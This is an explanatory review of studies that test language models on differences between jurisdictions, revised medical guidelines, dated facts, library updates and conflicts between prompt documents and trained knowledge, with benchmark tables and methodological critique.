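Many legal questions have answers in words, which are harder to compare than numbers. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares conclusions under the laws of China, California and Germany. In one case, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification. In California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent, given before or after the purchase.

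The researchers wrote 385 such sets of facts, covering 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law, and turned them into 6,149 questions of three types. In the first, the model gives the conclusion for one named jurisdiction. In the second, it picks the right combination of conclusions for all three jurisdictions, and in the third, it assigns each jurisdiction a conclusion from a pool. Some wrong options are real rules from another jurisdiction.

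| Model | One jurisdiction | Combination of three | Assigning all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |

Yang and colleagues call the drop in the last column a "binding gap", meaning that models recognise the right conclusions but fail to attach them to the right legal system. That seems plausible for Llama, which placed California's conclusion correctly in 77.8% of cases and China's in only 42.4%, as one would expect if it mixed up some of the systems.

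GPT-5.6, by contrast, assigned all three conclusions correctly in 43.7% of cases, and each single conclusion in only 47 to 51%. So in most of its failures it got all three wrong, whereas a model that confused California with Germany would usually still place China correctly. The benchmark also included only questions on which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 had independently agreed on the answer. It would be odd for close successors of two of these models to fail more than half of such questions through ignorance of the law. The instructions or the answer format may account for much of the drop. Removing questions on which strong models disagreed probably also inflates the near-perfect scores on the easier tasks.

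CrossLex can't compare substitution with invention, because models choose their conclusions from a list and so can't invent one. The list includes swapped rules, which could reveal substitution, but the published scores don't separate them from other wrong options. Models had to write their own legal citations, and GPT-5.6's citation score fell from 60.0 on single jurisdictions to 18.7 on the assignment task, but the score doesn't distinguish a real provision from the wrong country from a made-up one.

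### Accuracy from state to state

Every year, lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned the 2023 edition of this comparison into LaborBench, a set of about 3,700 questions and answers. They also compiled StateCodes, a collection of statutes from all 50 states and regulations from 45, so that models could look up the law.

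The experiments used yes/no questions and models from 2024, such as GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3. Without documents, three models averaged 53.6% accuracy, barely better than guessing. With passages from StateCodes in the prompt, average accuracy rose to 65.6%.

For individual states, Hariri and Ho report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of the true yeses it finds). From memory, the scores ranged from 0.32 for Louisiana to 0.59 for Mississippi. With documents, they ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas. The documents raised Idaho's score by 0.30 but California's by only 0.05. States with fewer people tended to gain more (r = −0.40).

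These differences are hard to interpret, partly because of how F1 works. If a share *p* of the true answers is yes, a program that always answers yes has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1:

```
F1 = 2p / (1 + p)
```

A program that always answers yes would get an F1 score of 0.67 when half of the true answers are yes, about the same as the average model with documents. If the share of yeses varied from 35% to 68% between states, the program's score would range from 0.52 to 0.81, which is as wide as the gap between Virginia and Arkansas. The models also leaned towards yes, with an average recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.57, so some of the spread may not reflect what they know about each state.

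The answer key is also less accurate for some states than for others. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested STARA, a research tool that searches state codes, and examined all 181 cases in which it answered yes and the Department's comparison indicated no. STARA was right in 135 of them, and the lawyers had missed a provision. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%. The key had nine omissions in 31 questions for Michigan and none for Arizona or Kentucky. A model could therefore score badly on Michigan because its correct answers were marked wrong.

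A wrong yes or no also doesn't show where the error came from. When Feng turned the Medicaid questions into yes/no questions, each of the 910 reproducible wrong answers matched several sources, about 50 on average. So LaborBench's scores can't show whether a model used another state's rule or guessed.

At least for STARA, a tool that reads the statutes, old rules caused more errors than other states' rules. Only two of its 181 disputed answers cited the wrong state. Another 44 were reasoning errors, and many of those involved expired rules that remain in the state's code. For Michigan, STARA cited a formula that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000.

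### The same problem in three cities

Legal systems divide up their rules differently, which makes it hard to ask equivalent questions about each. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) therefore based the test in *Place Matters* on people's practical problems. They took 100 questions about housing, work, family, crime and traffic from a legal-advice forum on Reddit, removed clues to the original location, and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to answer each question, cite a specific provision and summarise it.

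The researchers sampled each answer ten times and kept the most frequent version, for a total of 900. Two lawyers then looked up the cited provisions and compared them with the summaries.

| Place | Any error | Major error | Different laws cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 37 |
| London | 55% | 37% | 78 |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 62 |

In a typical minor error, a model correctly stated that a California landlord has 21 days to return a deposit, but cited the wrong subsection. A major error concerned a defendant in Sydney who flees before the final court date. The model cited a real section of an act and described it as a power to issue an arrest warrant, but the section deals with offenders who challenge the loss of parole.

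Only 0.5% of answers cited a law that didn't exist, but it may not have been rare for models to invent the contents of real laws. The lawyers compared each summary only with the law of the named place, so an answer about Sydney that described California's rule would have received the same label as one that described a rule that exists nowhere. *Place Matters* can therefore show where models make more errors, but not how many of those errors come from substituting another place's law.

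Answers that recurred in more of the ten samples were wrong less often (rank correlation −0.89). But repetition doesn't prove that an answer is correct, since GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same wrong number twice on 62 of Feng's 153 items.

An earlier study, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), asked four models about US federal court cases and found error rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models did better on famous cases and on cases from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose area includes California. Those rates are now of historical interest, but the study raised a lasting concern about "monoculture", in which models repeat the best-known law and overlook the differences between courts and places.

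### Thin coverage, dominant places and old values

Curran and colleagues suggest that models know less about places that appear less often in their training data. Results on Australian law give this some support. Of the answers that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies nationwide, 39.4% contained an error. All 32 answers that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales, contained at least a minor error. The larger gains from documents in less populous US states are also consistent with this explanation, as are some of the CrossLex results. Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, scored 94.8% on Chinese law, 89.6% on Californian law and 57.1% on German law. Germany is not a small jurisdiction, so the amount of text in the training data may matter more than the size of the place.

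However, none of these studies measured that amount of text. Los Angeles may also be easier because four large California codes cover most everyday problems, while London's rules are spread over many separate acts. Some results also don't fit the pattern. Models in LaborBench did best from memory on Mississippi, and those tested by Dahl and colleagues did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential appeals court. Even where thin coverage explains why a model lacks the right answer, it doesn't explain why the model gives a particular wrong answer.

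A second explanation is that models default to the rules of well-covered places. They do this when a question names no place. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked seven models 60 such questions about laws and public services. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed US rules in 74.5% of replies to English questions and China's rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese questions. Without that instruction, many replies compared countries or stayed general. But because the questions named no place, the results can't show that models still default this way once the user has named one.

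Feng tested whether strong knowledge of one state's limit crowds out another's when the question names the state. If it does, limits that a model gets right for their own state should appear unusually often as wrong answers for other states. Neither model showed significant "leakage" of this kind (p = 0.41 and 0.66). The test could use only 35 source states whose limit no other state shares, so it may easily have missed a real effect.

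The traceable errors don't settle whether models default to a dominant state. GPT gave New York's 405% for infants in New Mexico, which fits that idea, but it also gave Maryland's figure for pregnancy in Louisiana, which fits less well. Weaker models seem to rely more on a default number than on a dominant state. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B repeated a default value in about three quarters of their answers and got only about 3% right. Experiments that add country labels to training documents can test more directly whether a model distinguishes between places.

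Outdated values are the best-supported explanation for the errors, at least for the stronger models. In Feng's main count, Claude reproducibly gave a state's own old value on 22 items, more than twice as often as it gave another state's value. GPT did so on 16 items, fewer than the 25 on which it gave another state's value. A similar link appears in a second programme, where Feng asked about unemployment benefits and the wages that states tax to fund them. All nine models' wrong answers matched the records of the state in question more often than shuffled answers did. Both programmes use figures that change regularly, through state revisions or updates to the poverty line, so there are many old values for a model to repeat. Rules such as whether a 16-year-old can cancel a contract change much less often, so a wrong answer about them is less likely to be an outdated law.

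## Tests with dated facts and revised medical guidelines

Medical societies revise their guidelines every few years, and the old versions stay in the journals. Each version has a date, so a tester can ask for the current rule or an earlier one. The Medicaid questions covered a single month, so they test whether a model gives an old value by mistake, but not whether it can give that value on request.

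### 721 questions from revised guidelines

For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test called TempoMed-Bench from about 23,000 papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical research. A language model linked each guideline to earlier ones from the same organisation on the same topic, giving 3,411 chains of versions. A model then searched for recommendations that had changed, and another checked that both versions concerned the same patients and the same decision. Extra detail or firmer wording didn't count as a change. These checks, and the need for the full text of both versions, left 721 pairs, each with one multiple-choice question.

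One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, high blood sugar and a fatty liver. It asks how to diagnose her under the guideline that the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity issued in 2024. The options amount to:

- obese, because her waist confirms excess fat (the 2024 rule)
- not obese, because her BMI is below 25 (the 2022 rule)
- obese on her waist measurement alone (wrong under both)
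- a body scan now, but no diagnosis until her BMI reaches 25 (wrong under both)
- "I don't know"

GPT-5 chose the current rule in about 71% of its answers and the old one in 15%. The last column below leaves out "I don't know" and unusable replies, which made up about 9% of answers from the three GPT models.

| Model | Current rule | Old rule | Wrong under both | "I don't know" | Correct when it chose a rule |
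|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 71.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% | 0.1% | 60.2% |

When GPT-5 chose a wrong rule, it chose the old one five times as often as the two distractors combined. Some of its choices of the old rule may be guesses, since a rule that doctors once followed is likely to look more plausible than a distractor.

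The rate of "I don't know" answers ranges from 0% to 37% across models, which distorts the accuracy ranking. MedGemma 4B, the smaller of two medical models from Google, scores higher than the 27B version only because it almost never answers "I don't know". GPT-4o gave the old rule less than half as often as GPT-4.1, but it also gave the current rule 26 percentage points less often.

### No sudden drop at the training cutoff

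Guan and colleagues found that accuracy on current rules fell roughly linearly as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' training cutoffs. They suggest that accuracy fell because newer guidelines appear less often in training text, the same explanation Cipollone and colleagues gave for recent software releases. The multiple-choice format may also hide a drop at the cutoff, because a model trained on reports of the trials behind a new guideline can sometimes guess the guideline's recommendation.

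Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, searched Dolma, the public text collection used to train the OLMo 2 model, for the titles of Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. Titles of older reviews tended to appear more often. Outside medicine, *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports a similar decline in performance on French quiz questions about recent decades, though the decline was smaller for several larger models.

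Vladika and colleagues also report that eight models gave an outdated verdict on 32 to 41% of 512 medical questions for which the evidence had changed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each question had three possible verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information) and random guessing would give the outdated one a third of the time.

### Current rules in answers about the past

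Guan and colleagues asked about old rules by changing only the year in the question. In the obesity example, changing 2024 to 2022 made the correct answer "not obese". The models' accuracy on these historical questions was 25 to 54% of their accuracy on current ones.

| Model and search tool | Current rules | Old rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
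| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

The scores without tools almost exactly match the last column of the previous table, so they probably leave out abstentions and unusable replies too.

When asked for current rules, GPT-5 chose the old ones about 17% of the time. If it ignored the year, it would choose them just as often when asked for the old rules, but it did so 37.7% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the figures are about 19% and 27.4%. Both models therefore adjust their answers to the year, but not enough. The questions may widen the gap between scores on old and current rules, because a language model wrote each patient's story and answer options with the newer rule as the correct answer, and these stay the same when the year changes.

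In another test, Guan and colleagues asked about both the old and the new rule for every year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old rule to the new one at the right time for 3.6% of the guidelines, and GPT-4.1 for 1.8%. GPT-4.1 accepted only the new rule, whatever the year, for 21.8%. Most of GPT-5's answers followed no clear pattern. The test is harsh, since all 54 yes-or-no answers about a guideline must fit the expected pattern, and the expected answer seems to be the old rule even for years before the older guideline came out.

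Searching the medical literature changed accuracy by −3 to +14 points. It helped more with old rules than current ones in all four comparisons, but GPT-5 still got only about half of the old rules right. Guan and colleagues blame conflicting documents. In their example, the agent found the right guideline on a type of digestive tumour but also collected other pages, and answered wrongly.

A model can do much better when it receives the right document directly. In *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, GPT-4's advice on hepatitis B agreed with the 2024 World Health Organization guideline 51% of the time without access to the text and 91% with it. The study used only five cases, all written so that the 2015 and 2024 guidelines called for different treatment.

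### Why models err in both directions

When a model has learned both an old rule and its replacement, it tends to default to the one with more support in its training text. This can explain both outdated answers to current questions and current answers to questions about the past. Including a year in the question helps, but sometimes not enough to change the answer.

Other outdated answers come from missing knowledge. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, therefore check whether an answer was still true at the model's knowledge cutoff. Llama 2, for which they use a cutoff of September 2022, named Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf held the office at the cutoff, so the model could not have learned about his successor's term. It also named Tuchel as coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, but he had left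 before the cutoff, so the cutoff does not explain that error.

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain and colleagues (2026) examined cases in which a model favored a former office holder but could also produce the newer one. Putting a date before the prompt brought out the newer name in 61 to 81% of these cases. Changing the activations in a single layer also flipped most of the answers, which suggests that the models had stored the newer fact but favored the old one. They tested four small open-weight models that had not received the extra training that turns a model into an assistant.

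*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) found the same preference in current assistants. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished its districts. Phan and Nguyen gave 67 models old addresses and asked for the province. Twenty models had information about the reform, in the sense that they gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform.

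Without that reminder, 14 of the 20 models, including GPT-6, named only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 52%. Adding "as of" with a recent month and year raised six models to 100%, though Claude Haiku 5.5 reached only 20%.

An old address can also suggest that the user is asking about the old provinces. That seems to explain the behaviour of Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which usually gave the new province first when the question used a place's new name. It doesn't explain the answers from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which gave the old province for 82% of the new names that had also existed before the reform.

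The position of the date also mattered. Developers often put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. When the date appeared there, 10 of 12 models with reasoning off still gave only the old province in 68 to 100% of answers. Even with reasoning on, GPT-6 did so in at least 70% of answers. When the question began with "as of" and the date, seven of eight reasoning models never gave the old province alone.

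A date can also lead a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. When given a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began to assign places in unchanged provinces to neighbouring provinces, and their accuracy on those places fell by 18 to 21 points. A test limited to facts that changed would miss these errors.

### Right answers with wrong dates

Early question sets scored only the answer. SituatedQA, by Zhang and Choi (2021), contains questions whose answers depend on when they are asked. TempLAMA, by Dhingra and colleagues (2022), uses nine sentence templates to test facts for a given year, such as the name of a country's president. FreshQA, by Vu and colleagues, has 600 human-written questions whose answers need regular updates. *How often do Answers Change?*, a recent successor by Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), also sorts questions by how often their answers change.

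In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated questions from databases that record when each fact began and ended. They could therefore check the dates in a model's explanation as well as its answer. In one case, a model correctly named the current king of Sweden but gave the wrong date for the start of his reign.

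Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, answered 56.9% of questions about current Wikipedia facts correctly on average. When the dates also had to be right, the figure fell to 35.2%, so nearly two in five correct answers came with a wrong date. On same-sex marriage laws, the figure fell from 83.5% to 40.7%. This drop may be larger because there are few legal statuses to choose from, which makes the status easier to guess than the date.

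Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates may no longer hold. But the distinction still matters, because a model that has learned a rule but not when it took effect can't reliably identify the years the rule applies to.

Models sometimes match a date in the question without working out which date the question is asking about. Kim and colleagues asked which US president's term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001. No president's term ended then, but a model answered Bill Clinton, whose term ended on 20 January 2001.

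Bajpai and Chakraborty (2025), in *Temporal Referential Consistency*, compared questions that give a date with questions that name an event instead. For example, they asked where the historian Jaroslav Pelikan worked right before January 1949, or right before Concordia Seminary, where he started that month. On such pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact answer 36.4% of the time when the question named the event and 25.4% when it gave the date. Giving the model examples with worked-out reasoning narrowed the gap to about four points.

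### Telling a model to answer as of a past date

A user or researcher can also tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this instruction in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* and found that it worked fairly well for direct questions, but less well when a later event affected the answer only indirectly. For example, a model asked to answer as if it were 2019 should say that Tokyo will host the Olympics in 2020, although the Games were later postponed to 2021.

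Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, added two short steps before the answer. For a cutoff at the end of 2020, their prompt amounts to:

```
Use only what the public knew before 2021.
1. State this limit in one short sentence.
2. Name a relevant fact or event from before 2021, with its year.
3. Answer the question.
```

The added steps helped most with indirect effects:

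| Model | Direct facts, instruction only | Direct facts, with both steps | Indirect effects, instruction only | Indirect effects, with both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 80.3% | 39.0% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 74.3% | 50.5% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.7% | 78.8% | 61.6% | 70.2% |

Even with both steps, the models missed 20 to 26% of the direct questions and 30 to 41% of the indirect ones. They had answered all of these correctly without a cutoff, so they had the later facts but failed to exclude them. Scores on defining words whose meaning had changed improved by at most about four points.

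Asai and colleagues also asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with a cutoff at or before the event. The two steps raised its success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the correct answer was always "no", so a prompt that merely made Llama say "no" more often would also have raised the success rate.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered scores. GPT-4o's score on indirect effects fell from 50.5% to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. In one example, a model had to use only knowledge from before 2021 to answer whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender. Its response described the June 2021 vote, stated that it had no information about that period, and gave the answer "no".

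Later knowledge can affect an answer without appearing in the reasoning. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to forecast events using only what was known before 2023. Without this instruction, the models did better on events covered by their training data than on events after their training cutoffs. The instruction closed only 48% of that gap. Models trained specifically for reasoning had larger remaining gaps than the others, although 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the date limit they were given.

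## Tests that put current documents in the prompt

A developer can put the current release note, statute or guideline in the prompt, but the model may still answer from its training when the two conflict. Someone using pandas 2.0 might paste in the note saying that `append` was removed and still get code that calls `append`, because the model was trained on so much older code that uses it. The model might also switch to `concat` but pass it the wrong arguments.

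The tests described so far provide little evidence of how models use a current document in the prompt. The function descriptions that helped models in LibEvoBench left out all version information, and agents that searched for medical guidelines could retrieve conflicting pages. In the following experiments, researchers chose the document and put it in the prompt themselves.

### 270 library updates

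Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes to Python libraries such as NumPy, SciPy and pandas: 45 deprecated or removed functions, 128 changed functions and 97 new ones. All came from versions released after December 2023, and the 11 models they tested had earlier training cutoffs.

Each model had to write a short program that used the function correctly. The simplest prompt only described the change, for instance that SciPy had removed its `histogram` function and that programmers should use `numpy.histogram` instead. A longer prompt added the function's documentation. The longest also included instructions to reason first, then check the code against the documentation and fix any mistakes.

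GPT-5 mini judged whether each program tried to adopt the change. The researchers then ran those that tried, with the new version of the library installed. With only a description of the change, 74.6% of programs adopted it, and 42.6% of those ran. Documentation raised these figures to 92.9% and 66.4%. Adding reasoning and self-checking raised the share of adopting programs that ran to about 73.9%. The paper reports this gain of about 7.5 percentage points as 11%, which is the relative improvement.

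These run rates leave out every program that ignored the change. As a share of all programs, those that adopted the change and ran were less common:

| Kind of change | Description only | With documentation | With reasoning and self-checking too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated or removed function | 31% | 73% | 78% |
| Changed function | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| New function | 33% | 61% | 73% |
| All changes | 34% | 58% | 67% |

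Changed functions were the hardest, perhaps because the name stays the same and often only one parameter differs. Documentation even lowered two models' run rates on these functions, from 77.7% to 70.2% for GPT-4o mini and from 41.9% to 14.3% for CodeLlama 13B. With reasoning and self-checking, the rates rose to 76.8% and 64.2%.

Even with the longest prompt, 195 programs did not adopt the change at all. Of these, 42.1% ignored what the prompt said about it, 16.4% used only the old function, and 12.3% mixed old and new. For example, when GPT-4o mini had to demonstrate NumPy's new function `unique_values`, it called the older `np.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`.

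Another 781 programs adopted the change but failed to run. The model used wrong parameters in 26.6% of them and made false assumptions about the function's behaviour in 16%. In 47.9%, the error was unrelated to the update, and many of these were syntax errors.

So almost half of the crashes reflect weak programming more than a conflict with old knowledge. The new functions may not involve much conflict either, since a model has no outdated signature to recall for them. The study has no comparison set of unchanged functions, so it can't show how many failures the conflict caused.

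The models were also small or old, so current assistants probably do much better. Ten were open-weight models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, and the best performer was GPT-4o mini, whose training data ends in October 2023. Ashik and colleagues suggest training models on examples of moving code from one version to the next.

### Invented deprecations

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, invented changes to Python, so the prompt was certain to contradict what the models had learned. They had Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters solve ordinary Python problems and noted which functions and operators each solution used. Then they gave each model the same problem again, adding that Python had removed one of the functions or operators it had used.

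The models mostly kept using the "removed" function or operator. The 8B model used the function in 83% of its solutions and the operator in 89%, while the 1B model used each in about 95%. In another condition, the prompt named a replacement that was identical to the old function except for `new_` in front of its name. The 8B model then used only the replacement in 26% of its solutions, only the old function in 52%, and both in 14%.

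Python's developers are very unlikely to remove an operator such as `+`, so a well-informed reader would doubt a statement that they had. Whether the model was wrong to ignore the statement depends partly on the wording, which Bae and colleagues varied at random. Some prompts made a claim about Python or its latest version. Others asked the model to imagine a language like Python except for the change, so doubts about the real Python wouldn't justify ignoring it. The published results don't separate these wordings.

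Even an assistant with good reason to doubt the statement should say so. If it silently uses the function, the user can't tell whether it rejected the statement or overlooked it. Complying is also often safer. A program that adds numbers in a loop works whether or not Python has removed `sum`, so even a sceptical assistant has little reason to use it. Calling `new_sum` is riskier because the program will crash if the statement is false. The 83% figure is therefore better evidence of a fault than the results for replacements.

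### Outdated documents that override correct answers

Models can also trust a document too much. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested this with 317 rules and recommendations that had been correct until an official source changed them. They cover medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. The test works as follows:

1. The model answers a question without any document. Only correct answers count from here on.
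2. The model gets the same question with a short retrieved text that gives a year and the old recommendation.
3. The researchers count how many of the correct answers turn into wrong or unclear ones.
4. As a control, the model gets a text in the same format with the current recommendation.

When given the outdated version under a neutral heading, with no instruction about the text, Llama 3.1 8B lost 30% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5 7B lost 37%. In the other three fields, these models lost between 15% and 44%. Adding an instruction to follow the text whenever it conflicted with prior knowledge raised the medical losses to 66% and 75%. In the control, six open-weight models gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions. This suggests that the models could use a document but often followed it even when it was out of date.

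The main comparison of the four fields included the instruction to follow the text:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

These prompts also introduced the outdated text as the "most current" documentation. A model that gives the old answer is following the prompt, so the table measures compliance with the prompt as much as judgement. The neutral condition is closer to ordinary retrieval, but its results come from two small models.

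Models with good knowledge can also have this problem. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but an outdated text led it to change 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It changed only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these samples are small.

In a second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old text and changed only the date for which the model had to answer. They used 50 rules with an official end date and asked about a day before it and a day after it. A model that handles dates correctly should give the old answer the first time and the current answer the second time. The table shows how many percentage points less often each model gave the old answer after the rule had ended, so 100 is a perfect score:

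| Model | Dates only | End date stated in a sentence | End date stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Missing information partly explains the low scores in the first column. A guideline from 2015 may still apply in 2020, so its date alone doesn't show whether it has lapsed. The model has to rely on its training for when the guideline changed, and models often get such dates wrong. When the prompt stated the end date, the two large models almost always used it correctly.

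The researchers also copied the activations for the question's date from one prompt into the other. This moved most of the large models' preference from one answer to the other. Copying the activations for the document's own date had almost no effect. The stated end date therefore affected the answer because the models compared it with the date in the question.

A search system can also try to filter out old documents before the model sees them. Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents by both relevance and recency, which reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate. When the dates were wrong, the system never picked the current document.

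### Swapped collection dates

Web pages in a prompt may carry a collection date, which records when a program fetched the page, not when anyone last edited the text. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this date can change an answer when the evidence stays the same.

They gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page, along with a question about a particular day. In one example, the question is which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris plays for, as of 16 July 2025:

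| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Last edited | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Team given on the page | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Collection date in the first prompt | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collection date in the second prompt | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

Both prompts explain what the two kinds of date mean and have the same expected answer, the Boston Bruins. They differ only in which version has the collection date that matches the question.

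Across 595 pages, accuracy was 38 to 51 points lower in the second arrangement for all five open-weight models. Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. The share of outdated answers rose by a similar amount, so the models were mostly switching to the older version rather than declining to answer. Telling the models not to choose by collection date barely helped, and they still lost 38 to 51 points on a separate set of 128 pages.

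The effect remained when the question spelled out the month in words, so it doesn't depend on matching text. The losses grew to 92 to 96 points with invented companies and people, which the models couldn't have learned about, so the effect doesn't depend on the models' memory either. The conflict here is between two documents, and the models resolve it using the wrong date.

Reasoning reduced Qwen3.5 35B's loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points, but Nemotron 3 Nano lost 51.8 points even with reasoning. The newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, lost at most 2.3 points on the 128 Wikipedia pages, which could be chance. On the invented records, Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points at its low reasoning setting, mainly because it gave longer answers that contained the right one but failed the exact-match scoring.

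The large losses also require collection dates close to the date in the question, and the researchers assigned such dates on purpose. When both dates were months later, swapping them changed accuracy by at most about 6 points. Some web-scraping services supply collection dates, but Oh and colleagues have no figures on how often these reach a model's prompt.

Real collection dates had a smaller effect. The researchers had fetched all 128 pages on one day, months after the dates in the questions. Showing the model that date lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 15.2 points compared with leaving it out, and the drop was statistically clear in three of the five models. A developer can avoid the problem by removing the collection date from the prompt. A program can also pick the right version by its edit date before the model sees either one. For questions about the earlier date, this raised accuracy by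 15 to 31 points compared with showing both versions without collection dates.

### When models follow the prompt

Some of these models ignored a release note, while others gave up a correct medical answer because of one outdated sentence. Earlier research was just as divided. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, cites a 2021 study in which models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time and a 2024 study in which they followed the document about 96% of the time. The paper argues that such results come from three different situations, or regimes, each with its own main influence:

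| Situation | What should matter most |
|---|---|
| The model sees one document and a question | How coherent and assertive the document is |
| The model has already given its own answer when it sees the document | How well it knows the fact |
| The instructions say which source to use | The instructions |

To test this, Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films and books, and supplied a false answer in a single sentence as the document. A smaller test with 100 questions varied the instructions. The models repeated the false answer at these rates:

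| Model | Document alone | After its own answer, little-known facts | After its own answer, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

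The prediction about instructions held for all five models. When told to use only the document, they repeated its false answer essentially every time. This mostly tests whether models follow instructions, but the instruction had the largest effect in the study, and developers can easily control it.

The prediction about well-known facts held reliably for four models. Gemini's difference was small, and it was no longer significant when the analysis included evasive answers. The result for the other four is also hard to interpret, because the models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly without a document. For many little-known facts, they therefore had no correct answer to keep.

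Jeripity Venkata did not directly test the prediction about document quality, because every document was the same kind of short assertion. How the prompt presented the model's earlier answer also mattered more than expected. GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time when the user's message merely reminded it of its earlier answer, but 84.0% of the time when that answer appeared as its own previous turn in the conversation.

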